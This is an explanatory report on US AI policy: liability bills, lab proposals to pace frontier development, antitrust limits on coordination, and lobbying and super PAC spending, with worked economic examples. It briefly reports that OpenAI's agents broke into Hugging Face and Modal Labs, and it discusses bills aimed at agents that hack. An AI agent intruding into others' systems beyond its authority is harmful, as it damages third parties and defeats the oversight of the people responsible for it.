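Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". If federal officials approved each model before release, a lab could later argue, as Medtronic did, that the approval protected it from lawsuits, even if the lab had never asked for a liability shield.

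### Bills that would widen liability

Several members of Congress want to make labs easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim against developers. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the claim would cover defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and systems that are unreasonably dangerous when deployed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a section on "unconscionable" limits on liability, aimed at contract terms like OpenAI's. Labs would face new claims over models they had already sold because, as the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm came earlier.

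In the autumn of 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison, a threat that can deter them even if their company has no money. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

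Trahan went further on October 7 with a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The proposals differ most in how they treat a lab that was careless but not reckless. The table assumes the lab had published the documents SB 3444 required and followed its protocol.

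| Rule | Harm covered | A careful lab pays | A careless lab pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law today | Most injuries and damage | No | Yes |
| SB 3444 | Very large disasters of two kinds | No | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from defective AI products | Sometimes | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents | No | Yes, if it should have foreseen the hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties | Yes | Yes |

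Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside a lab, but the lab still cannot pay more in damages than its assets allow. A lab with $150 billion in assets would still spend $2.9 billion on precautions, as in the earlier example.

A negligence rule can do better if the lab is rich enough. Suppose a court treats $9 billion of precautions as reasonable care, so that a lab that spends that much owes nothing after an accident. A lab with $150 billion at stake would do better to be careless, at an expected cost of $6.7 billion. With $250 billion at stake, the expected cost of carelessness would also be $9 billion, and with anything more the lab would choose to meet the standard. New capital can therefore make a lab much more careful if courts can tell what reasonable care is, but they often cannot for a new technology.

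### Nuclear power and the case for a limit

Supporters of a limit can argue that if a lab could lose everything because a criminal misused its product, investors might refuse to fund it, even though the product helped many more people. Suppose a model gives its users $100 billion of benefits, earns the lab $10 billion in profit and causes $20 billion of harm on average. A lab that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the model, and society would lose benefits much larger than the harm it avoided. A single federal standard would also spare labs from guessing what juries in fifty states will consider reasonable.

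Investors don't seem to need this protection yet. They bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares after reading that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Their own liability is already limited to what they invested.

The nuclear industry is the best-known precedent. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability. Today an operator must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Above that amount, Congress decides whether to compensate victims. The Fukushima accident cost Japan close to $200 billion by its government's estimate, so a similar accident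 in the United States could quickly exhaust the fund.

In return for the cap on their liability, nuclear operators must hold a federal licence and, after a serious accident, give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Each owner may also have to pay for another's accident, which gives all of them a reason to monitor the others. SB 3444 offered labs fuller protection from liability without requiring insurance or a compensation fund.

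A similar fund for AI could pay victims more than ordinary liability does. If five labs each promised to pay $50 billion after a disaster at any one of them, victims of a lab with $150 billion could collect all of that and another $200 billion from the other four. But OpenAI, for one, does not have $50 billion to spare. A fund small enough for every lab to afford might cover only a small part of the damage from a disaster, and any liability cap that came with it would give the richer labs less reason to be careful.

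Opponents of a limit argue that lawsuits are the main reason for labs to be careful, because the United States has few binding safety rules for AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators made this argument for their bill. Bessent and Sacks also value liability, but they use it to argue against new rules. The case against new rules is weakest for the largest disasters. A lab that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay only a fraction of it, and nobody could sue after the extinction that Bessent described on television. Rules that apply before a model's release do not depend on how much the lab can pay.

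Weil has suggested that courts could award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a lab had risked a much larger one that no lab could pay for. In the earlier example, a lab with $150 billion would leave $850 billion of a disaster unpaid. If ten small accidents occurred for every disaster, punitive damages of $85 billion per accident would cover that amount on average. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. For an accident that did $1 billion of damage, that would usually limit them to less than $10 billion.

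## Rules and agreements that would slow competition

A company pays damages only after an accident. During 2026 the labs and their employees proposed rules that would apply earlier, while a company is still building a model. Many of these rules would also slow competition, which a company can profit from even if the rules prevent disasters.

### From an employees' letter to a plan for legislation

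After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the labs might have to pace AI development to give society time to adjust.

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not yet ask for one. Willison (2026) gives a later count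 of 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the much smaller lab Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI supported the effort but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want training to stop. According to Parekh, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya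 Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed.

The White House preferred voluntary measures. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

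In October, press reports described a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model, but only above a threshold of harm. A regulator could not block a model below the threshold, even if it had doubts about the model.

Amodei published a broader plan on November 30. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
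- The government or licensed outside firms would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab.
- A lab would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed pre-training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic also had a competitive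 reason to choose the shorter period, since a lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

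Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Text consists of tokens, and before each one the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower number means a better model. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and the result is hard to dispute once the labs have agreed on a text.

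Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. That can make a model far better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and keep making its models more capable.

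Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that started at that number would not have covered them.

### What a waiting period would change

Amodei intends the wait to address recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab has just finished a new model that would speed up development of its next one. With the old model's help, the next model would take 180 days to develop. The lab must keep using the old model for this work during the wait. The table shows how many days development would take in total.

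| Length of wait | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay a research project by only a week if its new model doubled the speed of research. A 90-day wait would lengthen the same project by half. If AI did nearly all the work, the 90-day wait would make the project more than five times as long, so the rule would restrain a lab most when progress was fastest.

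The wait restricts how a lab uses its new model in research, though under Anthropic's version, safety and security researchers can use the model from the first day. The lab could still sell the model straight away, but its income from later models would be delayed.

### When compliance costs weigh on smaller rivals

A company can benefit from a rule it has to obey. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm may profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as its competitors' costs rise by more.

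If complying with a safety law cost each lab $200 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.3% of its $68 billion in annualized revenue on compliance. A rival with revenue of $500 million would spend 40%. If that rival kept 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers, compliance would take its entire gross profit and leave nothing for research.

Anthropic would also pay the $200 million, and at a gross margin of 85% it would need about $235 million in extra sales to break even. If the small rival closed and half of its customers moved to Anthropic, the extra $250 million in sales would barely cover the cost. If ten such rivals closed and half of their customers moved too, Anthropic would gain about $2.1 billion in gross profit for the same $200 million.

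A law also costs less for a company that already does what it requires. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic framework would have required developers to publish a safety plan, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has evaluators inside the company, so it would spend little more, while a competitor might have to start from nothing.

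This effect is probably small under the November plan. Few companies with revenue of $500 million can afford to train a model near the frontier, and the plan would exempt the rest. The exception is a new lab with wealthy backers and few customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, whose founder signed the July letter. The effect also depends heavily on how lawmakers define the frontier. Anthropic's framework would start with thresholds based on compute and later move to ones based on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute in future. A capability threshold would then cover smaller companies as their models improved, unless it rose with the best models.

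### A race that no lab can leave alone

Research is the largest cost a slowdown could reduce. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

In a simple example with invented numbers, two labs sell similar models. If their models are equally good, each lab earns $30 billion a year after the cost of serving customers. Racing to build the next model costs $20 billion in research, and going slowly costs $8 billion. If only one lab races, it wins customers from the other and earns $50 billion before research costs, while the slow lab earns $10 billion.

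| Profit after research, $ billion | Lab B races | Lab B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A races | A 10, B 10 | A 30, B 2 |
| Lab A slows down | A 2, B 30 | A 22, B 22 |

Lab A and Lab B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and earn $10 billion, although each would earn $22 billion if both slowed down. The extra $12 billion would come entirely from spending less on research. Their customers would get weaker but perhaps safer models at the same price.

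A lab would be tempted to break an agreement because cheating would earn it an extra $8 billion in the first year. Suppose the other lab finds out within a year and both race from then on. Let *d* be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a lab today. In billions of dollars, keeping the agreement is worth 22 / (1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 30 + 10*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is more profitable if *d* is above 0.4, which is true of almost any company that expects to survive.

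That result assumes that the honest lab can catch up as soon as it races again. With recursive self-improvement it might not, because the cheating lab could use its better model to build a still better one, so a single year of cheating might decide the contest. An agreement among labs would therefore probably need inspectors, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking whether companies keep their commitments.

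Fear of accidents also changes the game. Suppose that racing by either lab costs both of them $10 billion on average, through disasters, lawsuits or a public backlash. A lab that races while the other goes slowly now makes $20 billion, less than the $22 billion it would make by going slowly too. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, because it breaks even instead of losing $8 billion. Each lab would now keep the agreement willingly if it trusted the other to do so. In both versions, a lab does worse by slowing down while its rival races. Anthropic has still slowed down a little by itself, with its 14-day wait and its delay to pre-training, while asking for longer waits that would bind every lab. The game can explain why the steps it took alone were small, but not why it took any. Judging whether such calls are sincere requires other evidence.

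### Protecting prices from cheaper models

High margins attract competitors that sell something almost as good for less. If cheaper models forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 10% and its sales volume stayed the same, it would lose $6.8 billion a year in revenue at its third-quarter rate. That is about two thirds of its adjusted profit at the same rate, and more than 30 times the compliance cost in the earlier example. Limits on cheap substitutes could therefore be worth much more to a leading lab than rules that add to small rivals' paperwork.

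Open-weight models are the obvious substitutes for the labs' own models, and many of the best come from China. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a statement supporting open models. Three days later, Willison reports, it published its own position, saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

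These measures would raise costs for the companies that undercut Anthropic. A Chinese developer with fewer chips and none of Claude's answers to train on would take longer to offer a similar model, and Anthropic could charge high prices in the meantime. Amodei justifies the policy by the danger that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States or that criminals will misuse the models, but the effect on prices would be the same whatever the justification.

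Mandatory testing could also be a heavy burden for open-weight developers. A company that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, fix faults after release or withdraw it, but a developer can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded. A tester with the power to block releases might therefore reasonably demand more proof of safety from an open-weight developer than from a closed one.

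### How a slowdown could hurt the labs

In the two-lab game, a lab can spend less as soon as it slows down. In practice, the labs have signed long contracts for compute, and Anthropic's bills for the year to September 2027 would come to about $71 billion whether or not it slowed down. If contracts fixed the whole $20 billion of research spending in the game, each lab would earn $10 billion after a joint slowdown, the same as before. A lab could use the idle chips to study safety or serve more customers, but only serving customers would bring in money.

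Delay also reduces what a fast-growing company is worth. Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year, and a slowdown makes all of Anthropic's future profits arrive one year later. The company's value today would fall by about 13%, or nearly $290 billion at its early-December share price. Halving its research spending would save only around $10 billion a year. A 15% increase in those later profits would offset the delay, and the slowdown could cause such an increase by, for example, letting each model sell at a high price for longer.

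By the same reasoning, delaying everything by six weeks would reduce the company's value by about 1.6%. But the shares rose when Anthropic announced its delay. Parekh notes that they were up about 8% in early trading, which implies a previous close of about $91.50, and they finished the day at $106.45. Investors may have seen little harm in the delay, or welcomed the attention to safety. One day's movement in a very volatile share is too little evidence to tell which.

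A competitor outside the agreement could do more lasting damage. In the game, slowing down saves each lab $12 billion, so the agreement costs the labs more than it saves them once an outsider takes more than $12 billion a year from each. According to Parekh, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If the American labs halved their pace and the Chinese labs did not slow down, a nine-month lead would be gone in 18 months. Export controls might slow the Chinese labs too, which helps explain why Amodei proposes the controls together with pacing.

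### Who would gain under each proposal

| Proposal | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| July letter: build tools for pacing | Nobody yet, because it limits no company | Nobody yet |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Labs that already have them, such as Anthropic | New labs near the frontier |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Labs a few months behind | The lab with the strongest model |
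| Power to block models above a threshold of harm | Labs with large safety teams | Open-weight developers close to the threshold |
| Agreed limits based on perplexity | Labs that rely on reinforcement learning | Labs that rely on better pre-training |
| Export controls and action against distillation | American labs that sell access to closed models | Chinese labs |

Anthropic would gain the most from rules that kept the labs in their present order. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the company was winning the race and preparing its IPO when Amodei called for pacing. But a waiting period would not preserve that order, because it would hold back whichever lab had just made the largest advance and give the others time to catch up.

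OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in revenue, so an agreement to slow competition would cut its largest expense. It also needs investors to keep funding its growth, and many were already reluctant. Negotiated limits might suit it better than a delay required by law, since it could help set the limits.

Alphabet could live on its advertising income through a long slowdown, while labs without a parent company struggled to raise money. But it would earn less from selling compute to Anthropic, and its Anthropic shares would lose some of their value. Similarly, a slowdown would give SpaceX's Grok more time to catch up, but Anthropic could end its contracts for SpaceX's computers on 90 days' notice if it needed fewer chips.

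### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among rival labs to improve their products more slowly would limit one of the main ways they compete, so it would be hard to defend.

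In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. Nine years later the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding and said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not make an exception for products that might be unsafe.

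Safety work that leaves each lab free to compete is much less risky. Labs can usually warn one another about a dangerous flaw or develop common tests, provided they do not also discuss prices or release dates. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A group of companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. Even if the answer is favourable, private parties, such as customers harmed by a slowdown, could still sue the labs and collect three times their losses if they won.

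*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued within days of Amodei's September essay, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of agreeing to slow down. Their complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case may be hard to win because courts look for facts that point to an actual agreement, and several executives endorsing the same idea may not be enough. The consumers would also have to show that a slowdown took place and harmed them.

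A law ordering every lab to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, because each lab would be obeying the government instead of keeping a promise to its competitors. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. An exemption therefore matters much more for Amodei's September plan and OpenAI's agreed limits than for the legislation Amodei proposed in November.

### The exemption and the government's answer

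Amodei had asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request by AI companies to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The narrow waiver would let labs compare test results, while the broad exemption might let them agree on when to release products.

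The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, responded on September 15 at Georgetown University. He said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) confirms these quotes and reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, not announcing a decision by the commission. He did not name Anthropic, and he said that Trump would set the government's AI policy. The administration later made the same accusation when it called the request "moat-digging", since a moat in business is something that keeps competitors out.

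Ferguson's worry is serious when a company gets both regulation and the exemption. Costly regulations could keep new labs out of the market, and the exemption would let existing labs stop competing with one another. Either alone is less dangerous, because without the regulations new labs could undercut those that agreed to slow down, and without the exemption existing labs would still have to compete.

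*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", but accepts that labs should talk about safety and proposes another way to organise the talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already be used to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion, or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance. Guidance would be a modest remedy. It could reassure a lab that wanted to share information about dangerous behaviour, without permitting labs to delay products together.

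### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, because the state can keep out competitors in ways a private company cannot. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of voicing fears that conveniently crush his competition.

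Anthropic's proposals give the charge some support. The company would face rules based partly on its existing practices, and its foreign competitors would face tighter limits on chips. Under its draft bill, the government could not block a model below the threshold of harm. If lawmakers set that threshold far above any current model, Anthropic could say it had accepted government control even though it had given nothing up.

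Amodei has long expected to be accused of seeking regulatory capture. He wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people made that accusation, and in November that it had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Those are a chief executive's claims about his own company, and the November plan is a better reply. It would exempt companies far from the frontier and let outside testers stop Anthropic from training its own models. There would be little reason to give the state that power if the aim were only to burden small rivals.

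Parekh explains that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a federal maximum, so that it had to persuade only one government. A minimum leaves Anthropic exposed to tougher laws in California or Illinois.

Other critics want strict rules but do not trust the labs to write or enforce them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar objection to the White House accord. She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). These objections apply more to the voluntary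 accord and to OpenAI's agreed limits than to a law that Congress writes and an agency enforces.

Even a well-written law can fail if inspectors grow too close to the people they inspect. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff for years and may come to see its problems as the staff do. A lab that chose its own auditor could also pick the most lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic's earlier framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

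The November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January, when they could write a stricter law than Amodei wants. For instance, they could keep the waiting period and the outside tests but refuse any antitrust exemption. The labs would then bear the costs of slowing down without gaining any new freedom to coordinate.

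## Lobbying and campaign spending

From 2023 to the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent between $7 million and $8 million on federal lobbying. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic, leading figures at the two labs and investors in OpenAI gave about $118 million to political groups on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation.

### What the law makes public

A company that employs lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter how much it spent, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. It does not have to name the officials or say which side it took. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 to "stymie regulation", but only the amount is on record, and the purpose is the group's interpretation. Employees usually have to register only if lobbying takes up at least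 a fifth of their work for the company, so a chief executive can often meet a senator without registering.

A trade association reports its own lobbying, but usually not what each member asked for. Companies can therefore use one to lobby for unpopular policies without publicly supporting them.

An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can give money directly to candidates within strict limits. Anthropic set one up in April 2026. Each employee can contribute up to $5,000 a year to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates, but it may not give them money or coordinate its spending with them. Both kinds of PAC must disclose their donors.

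Some non-profits, known as 501(c)(4) groups after a section of the tax code, can lobby and do some campaigning without naming their donors. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the public may learn only the non-profit's name.

Companies also hire people from government. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Former senior officials usually have to wait at least a year before lobbying their old department, but they can advise their new colleagues immediately, and nobody has to report that advice.

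### Six companies' lobbying bills

The table shows spending that the companies reported to Congress. It draws on PowerMap (2026), Raw Story, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Quartz (2026) and Tech Oversight. Meta's total for 2025 adds a fourth-quarter figure from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) to nine months of spending counted by Issue One, a non-profit that studies money in politics. A dash marks a missing figure.

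| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 19 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 7.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | – | 14.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| Microsoft | – | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | About 3 | 1.0 |

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, more than Nvidia, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

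*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, is the best guide to the other companies' spending in the third quarter. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That growth rate implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million, at least $1 million more than the figures above indicate. POGO may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms differently, so its growth rate is more useful than its total.

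Meta and Alphabet also lobby on issues such as online child safety and competition law, so their total lobbying spending doesn't measure what they spend on AI policy. Many other companies also lobby on AI. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

### Small bills and large prizes

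Anthropic spent about 22 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent about 23 cents per $1,000 in 2025, and Meta about 9 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

These sums are tiny compared with the benefits the companies seek. The tax credit that OpenAI requested in October 2025 could have been worth up to $175 billion on its Stargate data centres. Even if OpenAI had kept only a tenth of that, raising the chance of getting the credit by about one in 5,800 would have been worth as much as its entire lobbying spending for 2025.

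*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that federal limits on selling Nvidia's best chips to China had cost the company an estimated $50 billion in sales. Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, and President Trump relaxed the limits in July and lifted them in December. But Nvidia's chief executive also met Trump several times that year, and the administration was negotiating with China over trade, so the timing does not show that lobbying changed the policy.

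The labs spend surprisingly little on lobbying and campaigns if the possible gains are so large. One reason is that each would share the benefit with its rivals. Any data centre owner could claim an expanded tax credit, for example, whether or not it had lobbied for it. Extra money may also achieve little once a company can already get meetings with policymakers, and heavy spending can cause a scandal.

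### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

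Leading the Future's named donors are mostly four people. Citation Needed's page *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The tracker credits these sums to Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI as "related companies", but neither company gave the money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* notes that individual donations may not reflect an employer's views.

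| Donor | Amount, $ million | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | 50.0 | Leading the Future | Their own |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | 25.0 | Leading the Future | Their own |
| Anthropic | 40.0 | Public First Action | The company's |
| Dario Amodei and five other Anthropic staff | 3.2 | Public First's super PACs | Their own |

The distinction matters legally, but less when judging the donors' interests. Brockman helps run OpenAI and has a large financial stake in it. The couple's $25 million is more than three times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying between 2023 and mid-2026. Andreessen and Horowitz also invest in many smaller AI companies, which would find fifty sets of state rules harder to follow than a large lab would.

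The Leading the Future network raised $80.8 million and reported spending $37.3 million for or against candidates. It had just over $20 million left after the election, so it spent more than $20 million on other things, such as staff or general advertising. The network also routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

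### Anthropic's gifts to the other side

Public First, a rival network, formed a few months later to support stronger AI safeguards. Former congressman Brad Carson runs its Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and former congressman Chris Stewart runs its Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Both groups' parent non-profit is Public First Action.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the first gift could not pay for campaigns, though many people had assumed it would. Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement that both gifts were only for public education and policy work.

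The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from the campaigns. Suppose Public First Action has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend it on public education. If Anthropic pays for the education instead, the group can spend the $10 million on other things, including elections. Tax law adds to this effect. A 501(c)(4) group may campaign only if campaigning is not its main activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on elections.

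Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, with $20 million from Anthropic and the rest from other donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In April, Anthropic had been the only publicly named donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Anthropic's employees also donated their own money to influence elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million in donations from six of them to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei. Others gave directly to candidates. By June, the campaign of Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York, had received 80 contributions from Anthropic staff totaling $263,000, according to Transformer.

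When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said the policies it supported were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. Citation Needed notes that critics think these policies would help Anthropic's business.

Campaign reports show that Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million by late October, more than 60% of Leading the Future's final total. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the reports do not support this.

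### The contest over Alex Bores

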